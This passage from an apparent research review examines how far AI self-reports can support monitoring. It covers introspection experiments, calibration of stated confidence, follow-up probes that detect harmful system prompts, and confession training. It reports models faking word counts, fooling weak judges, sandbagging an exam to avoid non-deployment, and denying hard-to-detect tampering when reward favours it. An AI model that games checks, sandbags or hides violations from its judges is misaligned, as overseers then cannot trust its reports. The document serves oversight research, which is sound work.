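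*Latent Introspection* (2026), by Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, offers some evidence on the other side. They injected one of nine concepts into a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and asked it to choose the concept from a numbered list. From an internal layer close to the output, they could recover up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which concept it was. Results varied widely between concepts, from "programming", which the model identified almost every time, to "bread", which it never identified. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this may show only that the injected concept is still active and influencing the choice, without the model having recognised anything about itself. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their experiment can't rule this out.

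Much of this dispute matters little for monitoring. A model that reports a problem when there is one can be useful even if it can't identify the problem. But if the model detects a problem and then guesses at the cause, its explanation deserves far less weight than its yes-or-no answer, and testers will be tempted to give a fluent, specific explanation more weight than it deserves.

### Where the signal disappears

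Researchers can follow a developing answer through the model's layers with the logit lens. This technique takes the activations of an earlier layer and applies the model's final step, which turns activations into token probabilities. The result is roughly the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about it. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" in the output was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. Inside the model, however, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100 per cent around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw something similar in their larger models. When the model wrongly denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in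 the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

An API customer would find very little of this, because token probabilities describe the output, and the signal has faded by then. A customer who had to rely on sampled answers would need about 39,000 with an injection and 39,000 without to have a good chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.3 per cent from one of 0.2 per cent.

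Macar and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in Gemma3-27B. Some components, which they call gates, push the model towards answering "no" by default. Other components respond to an injection and suppress the gates when they are active enough. The model reports an injection only when this suppression overcomes the default.

The model's default answer comes from training. Before Gemma was trained to act as an assistant, it claimed to detect an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. To see when this changes, Macar and colleagues tested versions of another model, OLMo, saved at successive stages of its training. Training on good replies to copy did not help OLMo tell trials with an injection from trials without one. It learned to do this only with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies, one better than the other. False alarms then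 fell to almost zero, and OLMo still detected some of the real injections.

The same training also suppresses true reports. A model's tendency to refuse requests depends largely on one direction in its activations. When Macar and colleagues removed that direction from Gemma, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false-alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse. Training models to affirm that they have thoughts and internal states also raised their detection rates, which supports this explanation.

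### Models that deny having states

Developers have reason to discourage their models from claiming feelings, since such claims can mislead users. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured how often models deny having preferences or experience across 4,595 conversations with 115 models from more than 25 providers.

Each conversation had three turns. DeTure first asked the model what creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment. The model then wrote a response to that prompt. Finally, DeTure asked it to describe the texture of its thinking during the exercise and to rate it on 16 scales, such as cool to warm and automatic to intentional. The introduction to this survey cited recent research on introspection to make clear that an honest answer was welcome. Another language model marked each reply for denial, and people checked a sample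 of the marks.

Models denied having preferences in 11.4 per cent of first turns and denied experience in 18 per cent of the surveys. Most of the 115 models rarely did either, but the rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Denial in the first turn | Denial in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 family | 82–95% | 82–95% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 85% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 50% |
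| Llama family, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Near zero | Near zero |

Models from the same provider had similar denial rates, and DeTure takes this as a sign that each company decides on the answer and trains its models to give it. This is plausible, but DeTure did not compare models before and after training, and models from one company also share data and design. If training explains the pattern, it explains the low rates as well as the high ones. A Llama model that readily describes what its thinking is like may have learned to do so from human writing, and a Qwen model may have learned to decline.

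DeTure goes further and argues that the denials misrepresent something real, partly because models that deny having preferences still choose a prompt when asked. This is weak evidence, since a model that follows instructions will produce a choice on request. Also, 22 per cent of the first-turn denials weren't followed by a genuine prompt.

The remaining evidence is what the models chose to write about. DeTure took 100 prompts written by models that had denied having preferences and found recurring themes such as thresholds, archives and forgotten cities. A language model that analysed the prompts described them as a portrait of a self, but these themes are common in imaginative fiction. Conversations that began with a denial led to prompts about consciousness 31 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the others. DeTure's explanation is that training has suppressed the vocabulary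 of consciousness but left the models' interest in it intact. The figures fit at least as well with the models being less interested in the subject.

A denial may also be correct. Nobody can independently establish whether a model has experiences, and DeTure says the study measures whether a model's statements are coherent, not whether they are accurate. The study also scored "the question is genuinely uncertain" the same as a flat denial, although the uncertain answer may be the most accurate one available.

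Macar and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that a denial can conceal something, because they made the injections themselves and knew when a "no" was wrong. But it covers only a narrow kind of internal event, and it gives no reason to think that a model that denies being sad is sad. It also shows the danger of treating every denial as suppression, since the untrained Gemma, which had no habit of denial, reported injections in 42 per cent of control trials, where there were none.

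For monitoring, a denial's truth matters less than whether it ever varies. A model that replies "I don't have feelings" in every conversation gives an AUROC of 0.5 for any state. A tester can easily check for this by asking the question in very different conversations and seeing whether the answer changes. Variation is necessary but not sufficient, because wording alone can produce it.

### The wording of the question

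Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked their question about injections in 24 ways, combining four descriptions of the experiment with one of five background documents or none. They measured accuracy as the average of two shares: the injections the model reported and the control trials in which it correctly denied an injection. Guessing would give 50 per cent. With a correct technical description and no document, the 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 50.1 per cent. When they instead asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient to you right now", without explaining what they had done, it scored at least 68 per cent. It scored highest, 84 per cent, when they combined this vague question with a block of meaningless filler text.

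No single wording is best, because the effects differ between models. The table shows the results when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues kept the technical description and added a document arguing that language models can introspect.

| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

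A score of 37.9 per cent is worse than guessing. With the document in its input, Llama was more likely to report an injection when there had been none than when there had been one. A tester who developed the wording on either Qwen model and then used it on Llama would have obtained misleading readings.

Lindsey's results also depended on wording. When he asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, it answered yes 20 per cent of the time without an injection and 42 per cent with one, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Macar and colleagues found detection more stable in their two models. It survived several rewordings, including one with instructions to expect few injections and be cautious, but became unreliable when they gave hints about what an injection might feel like or recast the conversation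 as a story about two named characters. Giving an assistant a name and a personality also changes the role in which it answers, so customers may need to retest a question that was tested on the plain assistant.

In multiple-choice questions, a model may also favour an option because of its position in the list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues dealt with this by shuffling their list of concepts, repeating each trial five times and averaging the results. This works for any self-report that offers a choice of answers, and it requires only an ordinary API.

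### Answers that make a good impression

People tend to give more flattering answers when they know they are being assessed, and language models have shown the same tendency. In 2024, Salecha and colleagues reported this effect in models that are now old, in *Large Language Models Display Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys*. They gave the models items from a standard personality questionnaire and varied how many appeared together. A long list is easier to recognise as a personality test than a single item. As the number of items grew, the models described themselves as more outgoing and less anxious. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.2 standard deviations of human scores, which is a very large change. The effect remained when the researchers randomised the order of the items or paraphrased them.

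This is a good reason to put each question to a separate copy of the conversation, as Martorell and Bianchi did. A model that sees 18 questions in a row about its mood and conduct can easily infer that someone is checking on it. Separate copies help less if a single question reveals the purpose, as "Did you break any of your instructions?" may well do.

### Personality reports and behaviour

A model's self-description can be stable across wordings and still predict little about its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han et al., 2025) compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks. Training models to be assistants made their questionnaire answers more stable and made the traits correlate much as they do in people, but the answers did not reliably predict behaviour. Telling a model to adopt a personality changed its questionnaire answers as intended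 but had little or no consistent effect on how it acted.

A language model can give consistent answers to a personality questionnaire, with sensible relations between traits, by drawing on what people have written about personality. A psychologist who saw only the answers might call the questionnaire a success, since both are signs of a good scale.

Other self-reports do match behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald cite two examples. Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as making risky decisions, and found that the models could describe these tendencies when asked. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. DeTure mentions models that rated themselves as more harmful after training had made them so, and lowered the rating after further training corrected them.

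These findings are compatible with Han and colleagues' because the two studies asked different kinds of questions. "Are you a conscientious person?" is about conduct in countless situations, and a model can answer it from the general image of a helpful assistant. A question about which of two bets it would take concerns a specific act. Betley and colleagues also deliberately trained the tendencies they studied into the models, so those tendencies may have been stronger and more uniform than any a customer would meet in an ordinary assistant. Questions about specific acts have the further advantage that someone with only an API can check the answers, by offering the model the two bets in a fresh conversation and seeing which one it takes.

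## Asking a model whether its answer is right

Confidence is the easiest self-report to check because the tester needs only an answer key. The tester gives the model a few hundred questions, asks after each answer how likely it is to be right, and compares these estimates with the grades.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 80 per cent of the questions where it states 80 per cent confidence. Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It states 90 per cent confidence on ten and gets seven right, and 60 per cent on the other ten and gets five right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 10 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group, which here is 15 points, or 0.15. With real data, testers first have to sort the stated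 values into bins, and the result depends somewhat on how many bins they use.

The Brier score, which doesn't need bins, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The model in the example scores 0.255. It would have scored 0.24 by always stating 60 per cent, its overall success rate.

A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated and still not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. Some researchers use "calibration" to mean ranking instead. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), for example, defines it as how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, so two papers can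 report good "calibration" and mean different things.

In the example, the AUROC is 0.60. A tester who has seen the grades could replace every 90 with 70 and every 60 with 50. The calibration error would fall to zero, but the AUROC would stay at 0.60 because the order is the same. Only the order matters for a monitor that sends the most doubtful answers to a human reviewer.

### Stated confidence and round numbers

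According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), an early project trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage, such as "61%". Later models would do so on request. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that these percentages cluster at high round numbers, which is their best-known fault. One explanation the survey gives is that models imitate how people write about certainty.

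When a model's stated confidences cluster at one value, they do little to rank right answers above wrong ones. Suppose a model states 100 per cent for nine in ten of its right answers and also for nine in ten of its wrong ones. Most pairs of a right and a wrong answer are then ties, and the AUROC cannot exceed 0.505 even if the model ranks the remaining answers perfectly. Some small models come close to this. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they were right.

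Rounding a stated confidence does little harm if the confidence still varies with the chance of being right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on a task called LifeEval. Each model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables give the true chance. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded 90 per cent of its answers and had a calibration error of only 0.04. Claude Haiku 3 rounded all of them and had an error of 0.27, because its stated confidence averaged 80 per cent when its guesses had a 53 per cent chance of being right.

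### How well calibrated recent models are

Across six sets of questions, the models that Michael and colleagues tested had an average confidence of 88 per cent and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. On the hardest version of LifeEval, their average confidence was 34 per cent when the true chance of being right was under 10 per cent. Reasoning models were much better calibrated on this task, with an average calibration error of 0.04 compared with 0.15 for the others.

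This pattern makes monitoring harder because models are most overconfident on the questions where a warning would be most useful. A correction based on easy questions would also shift the confidence figures for hard ones in the wrong direction.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were calculations or puzzles about physical objects, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random and stating 25 per cent gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite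 at 0.367.

A low Brier score partly reflects getting more answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7 per cent of the time, and stating 82.7 per cent confidence for every answer would have given it a score of 0.143. Its actual score was clearly lower, so its stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But this is fairly easy on a question set that mixes arithmetic with unknowable facts, because a model can do well just by recognising the type of question.

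The same two models did much worse on harder questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is a leaderboard for a test of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Its measure of calibration error gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. An encyclopaedia article, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces the figures from February 2026, when Opus 4.6 answered 34 per cent of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 46 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 46 per cent correctly with an error of 50. In September 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard had an accuracy of 55 per cent and an error of 39, while the runner-up had an error of only 20. When Scale first published the test, errors were above 80 points and accuracy was below 10 per cent.

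These errors probably exaggerate how overconfident the models are in ordinary use. The test included only questions that several leading models had failed, which favours questions that models get wrong without noticing. The answer key also has mistakes, so a model that is confident in a correct answer can be counted as overconfident. The encyclopaedia article cites an investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which suggested that about 30 per cent of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

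*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful figures for monitoring, because it measured both ranking and calibration on fairly recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. On 1,953 answers from 20 benchmarks, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.30 and an AUROC of 0.61. Adjusting the stated confidence to fit graded answers cut the calibration error to 0.03 but did not change the AUROC, as in the invented example. Sorting these answers by stated confidence would work only a little better than sorting them at random.

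### How a model arrives at the number

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated when a model forms the confidence it states. The model could go back over the question and answer when someone asks how confident it is, or it could form a judgement as it finishes the answer and retrieve it later. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, on trivia questions.

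The results favour the view that the model retrieves a confidence estimate it has already formed. Steering the model at the line break just after the answer raised or lowered the confidence it later stated, while steering one token later had no effect. The researchers also copied the activations at that line break from a question on which the model was unsure into one on which it was sure. Its stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed.

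A final experiment cut the links through which the model draws on earlier text. Cutting its links to the question and answer at the moment of rating changed the rating in about 10 per cent of trials, no more than in a control condition. Cutting its link to the line break changed the rating in about 21 per cent. That is still a minority, so the model probably has other routes to the same information.

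In the models tested, stated confidence depends on an internal state that exists before the model is asked whether its answer is right, so the question cannot have created that state. This is encouraging for API customers.

The model's judgement of its answer draws on more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Those probabilities explained 10 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38 per cent. But the token probabilities were slightly better at predicting whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71 for stated confidence.

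Models may also have better information about their accuracy than they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found one direction in models' activations that gives a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy and another that corresponds to stated confidence. The two are almost at right angles, as one would expect if they were unrelated. Stated confidence can still help predict accuracy, because readings along two such directions can rise and fall together, and Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 is well above chance. But the finding suggests that a better question than "How confident are you?" might get more of this information from a model.

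### Asking fifty questions instead of one

Sam and colleagues' method replaces the single question with a fixed list of about 50 yes-or-no questions and uses a formula to weigh the replies. Sam and one of those colleagues, Finzi, had presented an earlier version at a workshop in *Eliciting Black-Box Representations from LLMs through Self-Queries*. The full method has five steps.

1. Put a problem to the model and record its most likely answer.
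2. Add a follow-up question to the problem and answer, and record the probability that the model replies "yes" and not "no". Use a separate copy of the conversation for every question on the list.
3. Add a few other figures, including the probability of "yes" when the model has not yet answered and the question is "Will you answer this question correctly?" For problems with a fixed set of options, also add the probability of each option.
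4. Grade the answer as right or wrong.
5. After collecting enough graded answers, fit a formula that turns the recorded figures into a chance of being right.

The formula is a logistic regression. It multiplies each probability *z* by a weight *w*, adds the products to a constant *b*, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

score = *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …

chance of being right = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score)

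Fitting means finding the weights that make the predicted chances best match the grades. Suppose there are two follow-up questions, "Are you sure?" and "Would you change your answer?", and fitting gives a constant of −2 and weights of 3 and −1.5. For a new answer, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.4 on the second. The score is −2 + 3(0.9) − 1.5(0.4) = 0.1, and the predicted chance of being right is about 52 per cent. If the second probability were 0.1, the score would be 0.55 and the chance about 63 per cent.

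The output may need a further correction before it can be read as a probability. Sam and colleagues gave right and wrong answers equal total weight in the fitting. This keeps the more common kind from dominating, but it makes the predicted probabilities too low for a model that is usually right.

### Results on question-answering, maths and code

Sam and colleagues tested three Llama 3 models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. They fitted the formula on up to 5,000 graded examples per task for the smaller Llama models and 1,000 for the others, then tested it on up to 1,000 more. The table gives the AUROC for two of the models. "One question" is the probability of "yes" to "Do you think your answer is correct?", and "activations" is a similar formula fitted to the model's internal state at the last token, which requires the weights.

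| Task | Llama 3 70B, one question | Llama 3 70B, activations | Llama 3 70B, follow-ups | GPT-4o-mini, one question | GPT-4o-mini, follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
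| WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval (invented content) | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| DHate (hate speech) | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | – | – | – | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| CodeContests (programming) | – | – | – | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The follow-ups nearly always beat the single question, often by a wide margin. The results for GPT-4o-mini are the better guide to commercial models, and they are lower, mostly between 0.65 and 0.8. For this model, a simpler method of sampling ten answers to the same question and checking how often they agree did slightly better on the two tasks with free-form answers, Natural Questions and SQuAD.

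Across the three Llama models and seven tasks, the follow-ups did better than the activations in 12 of 21 cases and worse in the other nine, including all three on hate speech. The comparison also puts the activations at a disadvantage, because they consist of thousands of numbers per answer, and a formula fitted to a few thousand examples or fewer can easily fit chance patterns in the data. This is much less likely with the follow-ups' 50 probabilities. The result shows that follow-ups are a practical substitute when labelled data are scarce, not that they contain more information than the activations.

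On BoolQ, 59 per cent of the Llama 70B answers that the formula flagged were wrong, compared with 41 per cent of those flagged by the single question. Even with the formula, a reviewer would check about two correct answers for every three wrong ones.

A shorter list of follow-ups takes less time and performs only a little worse. With Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, five to ten follow-ups gave an AUROC of about 0.9. The full list gave 0.95 but took about five times as long.

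Without token probabilities, a tester has to ask each follow-up question several times and count the yes answers. When Sam and colleagues simulated this for GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, the AUROC fell by less than 0.02. They derive an error in the fitted weights on the order of 1/√*n* + √*n*/*k*, where *n* is the number of graded examples and *k* the number of samples per question, so a larger set of examples also requires more samples per question. This can be expensive, because fifty questions with ten samples each take 500 requests for every answer the monitor checks.

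### Detecting harmful instructions and substituted models

A tester can use the same recorded probabilities to detect other things by fitting the formula to different labels. A system prompt contains instructions that a developer puts before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Sam and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini either one of three helpful system prompts or one of three harmful ones, such as an instruction to answer questions incorrectly. A formula based on the follow-ups identified which kind of prompt the model had received with 87 per cent accuracy for GPT-3.5 and 93 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. With only the single question about correctness, accuracy was 75 and 61 per cent.

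In a second test, the harmful prompt was an instruction to secretly insert bugs into code and otherwise behave normally. Accuracy was 99 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 100 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are impressive for a method that uses only replies to innocuous questions, but they come from a handful of prompts, and a formula fitted to those might miss other kinds of harmful instruction. False alarms from harmless changes seem less of a worry. Adding "You are a helpful and cautious assistant" to GPT-4o-mini's input changed the probabilities so little that a formula distinguished the two versions with only 54 per cent accuracy.

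A customer can also use the follow-ups to check whether an API is supplying the model they paid for. The method distinguished GPT-4o-mini's replies from those of GPT-3.5 and two Llama models with an AUROC of 0.998, and a Llama model from a compressed copy of itself with an AUROC of at least 0.97. The customer would first need to collect replies from a copy known to be genuine.

### Replies that are useful without being true

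Most of the questions on the list are unrelated to the answer being checked. GPT-4 wrote 40 of them, including "Can you create images?", "Do you have a personality?" and "Are you capable of generating poetry?" The true answer to "Can you create images?" is the same after every trivia question, so it cannot indicate which trivia answers are right. Only the model's probability of answering "yes" can do that, if it shifts slightly with the text before it.

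Sam and colleagues also tried replacing the questions with unrelated sentences, such as one about winds whispering through an ancient forest. The model's reactions still helped predict whether its answers were right, though the real questions generally worked better. Reactions to unrelated sentences are not self-reports, and they cannot be true or false.

For monitoring, then, whether a reply is true matters less than whether it relates to the outcome in new cases as it did in the graded examples. If a model became more likely to claim a personality when it was about to be wrong, that claim would be a good signal of error whether or not the model had a personality. The unexpected drop in stated confidence in Ferrara's Qwen model is the same kind of signal.

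The formula's success may also have little to do with self-knowledge. The follow-ups could just reflect how hard the problem is or how the answer reads, and another model might be able to judge both from the text. Hayes and colleagues trained a small separate model to predict whether an answer was right from the question, the answer, and labels for the benchmark and the model. It reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.61 for stated confidence on the same answers. They left the follow-up method out of their main comparison, so it isn't clear which method is better on current models.

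### Graded examples and refitting

A formula needs graded examples from the work it will monitor, which are easy to get for trivia but expensive for legal advice. If another model grades the examples, the formula learns to predict that model's grades, including its mistakes. Sam and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the maths and code answers, so the results for those tasks may have this problem.

The examples also go out of date. Sam and colleagues measured the drop in performance by fitting the formula on one task or model and applying it to another. The first two rows of the table are for Llama 3 70B, and the last two are for SQuAD.

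| Fitted on | Applied to | AUROC after the move | AUROC if refitted | One question, no fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Natural Questions | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Natural Questions | SQuAD | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

In the second row, the move removes almost all of the advantage over asking a single question. These moves are also fairly small, between two sets of factual questions or two sizes of the same model. The follow-up questions can be used to distinguish a model from a compressed copy of itself, so a customer should expect an unannounced update by the provider to change the probabilities. The formula will still produce plausible percentages after it stops being accurate.

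Correcting the percentages takes fewer graded examples than correcting the ranking. When Hayes and colleagues applied their separate model to four open-weight models it had never seen, its calibration error was between 0.21 and 0.30. Refitting its output on 100 graded answers from each model reduced the error to between 0.05 and 0.08. Refitting this way barely changes the order of the answers, so a formula that no longer ranks them well needs new weights. Sam and colleagues used at least 1,000 graded examples to fit their weights.

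## Asking a model whether it broke the rules

A model can produce a convincing answer by breaking its instructions. For example, a programming assistant might write code that passes the tests without doing the job, then describe the job as finished. Asking whether the answer is right may not reveal this, so a tester also has to ask what the model did. But the model may have learned to give a reassuring reply, and several groups have tried to train models to answer such questions honestly.

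### What a confession contains

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model. After answering a user, the model receives a system message requesting a "confession", which is a report on that answer. In it, the model lists every instruction and goal the answer should have met, including unstated ones. It then judges whether the answer met each one and gives its evidence. Finally, it lists any doubts and difficult judgements.

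In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its private reasoning, the model wrote that exact counts were hard to guarantee and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after the sentences as if it had counted the words. In its confession, the model marked this instruction as not met and wrote that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

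During training, a separate model, the judge, scores the confession on whether it lists every instruction, analyses each one accurately, and includes all the doubts. This score never affects the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and can earn another for admitting it. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, OpenAI's researchers added this step 25 per cent of the time. The judge doesn't need to know in advance whether the model broke an instruction. If developers had that information, they could penalise the violation directly.

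### How often the model admitted violations

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions, invented facts and scheming. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess was 4.4 per cent.

The 4.4 per cent figure for unconfessed violations appears to be a share of all runs, not just of those with a violation. It therefore doesn't determine the hit rate, the share of violations the model confesses, which is what a monitor needs. In 1,000 runs, it would mean 44 unconfessed violations. The model would have confessed to 91 per cent of its violations if it broke an instruction in 500 of those runs, but only 56 per cent if it did so in 100.

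When the model failed to confess, it was usually because the instructions were ambiguous or it hadn't noticed its mistake. This is reassuring about its honesty, but confessions are least useful for mistakes the model doesn't know about, so a customer needs another check to find those.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared confessions before and after a slightly improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model rarely accused itself falsely. The trained model was much more likely to name bad behaviour, when it had occurred, as the reason it had failed an instruction, while the untrained model more often said it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred.

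The results got worse on one test, where the model appeared to confess less fully after training. The test concerned sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model took an exam after reading that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the failures the researchers read, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

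A model's admission of what it did does not explain why it did it. Anyone with API access can investigate the reason by running the same exam without the sentence about deployment. If the score rises, the sentence affected it, whatever motives the model reports.

### Confessions and the chain of thought

In a confession, the model answers a fixed set of questions, so it may leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about. A chain of thought is less restricted and might reveal it. But developers can train the model to be honest in its confessions, and Barak and colleagues report that confessions still worked when the model had answered without writing any reasoning.

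They also gave a separate monitoring model the chain of thought, the confession, or both, and measured how well it detected influences on the answer. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though the confession sometimes helped. The comparison was somewhat unfair to confessions because many tests concerned whether a hint or bias had affected the answer, not whether the model had done anything wrong.

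According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says that the chain of thought of Astra, its leading model, is substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6. This strengthens the case for developing confessions, though it is not evidence that Astra would confess honestly. API customers rarely get the raw chain of thought, so they can seldom choose to monitor it instead of using confessions.

### Why admitting a violation can pay

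The case for confessions rests on a comparison of expected rewards. Suppose a model has broken a rule and earns 1 for a confession that the judge accepts and 0 for one that it rejects. If the judge accepts every true admission, admitting the violation earns 1. If the judge catches a false denial with probability *p*, denying it earns 1 − *p* on average. Admission therefore earns more whenever *p* is above zero, even if the judge misses most false denials.

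Real judges sometimes reject true admissions as well. If the judge accepts a true admission with probability *q*, admission pays *q* and is the better choice when

*q* > 1 − *p*

Barak and colleagues consider a judge that accepts half of all false denials. With this judge, admitting a violation is the better strategy for the model as long as the judge accepts more than half of all true admissions. They expect that rate to be high because a model that cheated can describe exactly how it did so, which leaves the judge only one claim to check. Without an admission, the judge would have to search the whole answer for possible faults.

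One experiment deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the answer and the confession. The task was to write sentences of set lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. As training went on, the model learned to fool the judge with false word counts, so the judge became worse at recognising answers that broke the length rule. But a judge that cannot reliably count 18 words can still accept a plain statement that the count is wrong. The model's confessions became more accurate over the same period, and it eventually confessed to nearly all its violations.

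### Violations the judge cannot detect

A model can expect to do better by denying a violation that is hard both to detect and to explain. Critics of the method give the example of a model that has subtly tampered with a measurement. The judge has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the tampering if the model keeps quiet, and a 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding a true explanation and marking it down. The table compares this with an invented case of obvious cheating and with a violation that the judge can never detect.

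| Violation | Chance of catching a denial (*p*) | Chance of accepting an admission (*q*) | Admission pays | Denial pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious cheating | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Subtle tampering | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Undetectable, with a perfect response to admissions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the incentive to confess has disappeared, and denial would earn a higher reward if the judge ever rejected a true admission. The model could also leave out the tampering but admit a few minor faults, which would make the confession look thorough.

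OpenAI's researchers reply that they are looking at ways to give the judge more computing power than the model it judges, which should raise *p*. They are also adjusting the rewards so that failing to report tampering carries a heavy penalty. But for the tampering in the table, the penalty would have to be more than 49 times the ordinary reward before admission brought a higher reward on average, and if *p* is zero, no penalty would be large enough.

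The critics suggest a bonus for admitting something serious. For the tampering in the table, a little over 5 per cent of the ordinary reward would be enough. The bonus can work even if the judge never catches a denial, but the judge must understand the admission. If *q* were only 0.2, the bonus would have to be about four times the ordinary reward, and a judge that is easy to persuade would also give it for invented offences.

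Another objection is that the model may learn to predict the judge's verdict instead of reporting what it did. Both policies produce the same confession when the judge is right, but predicting the verdict gets more reward when the judge is wrong. Training can average out random errors by the judge, but these errors all push the model towards predicting the verdict. The word-count experiment is only partly reassuring, because its judge could recognise a true admission. It doesn't show what happens when a judge can't confirm a fault even after the model has explained it.

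Developers could set up tasks with a form of cheating they know about in advance, and reward the model for reporting it. The judge would then have the right answer even for cheating that is very hard to spot. This works only if the habit of reporting carries over to tasks the developers didn't prepare, and a capable model may learn to recognise the prepared ones.

When a customer uses the model, no judge rewards its confession, so its honesty depends entirely on habits from training. The researchers hope to make honest confession something like a reflex that works even when the model is sure it isn't being trained. They accept that a model with long-term goals might try to defeat the reflex by adding misleading text to its own input.

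### Whether training beats simply asking

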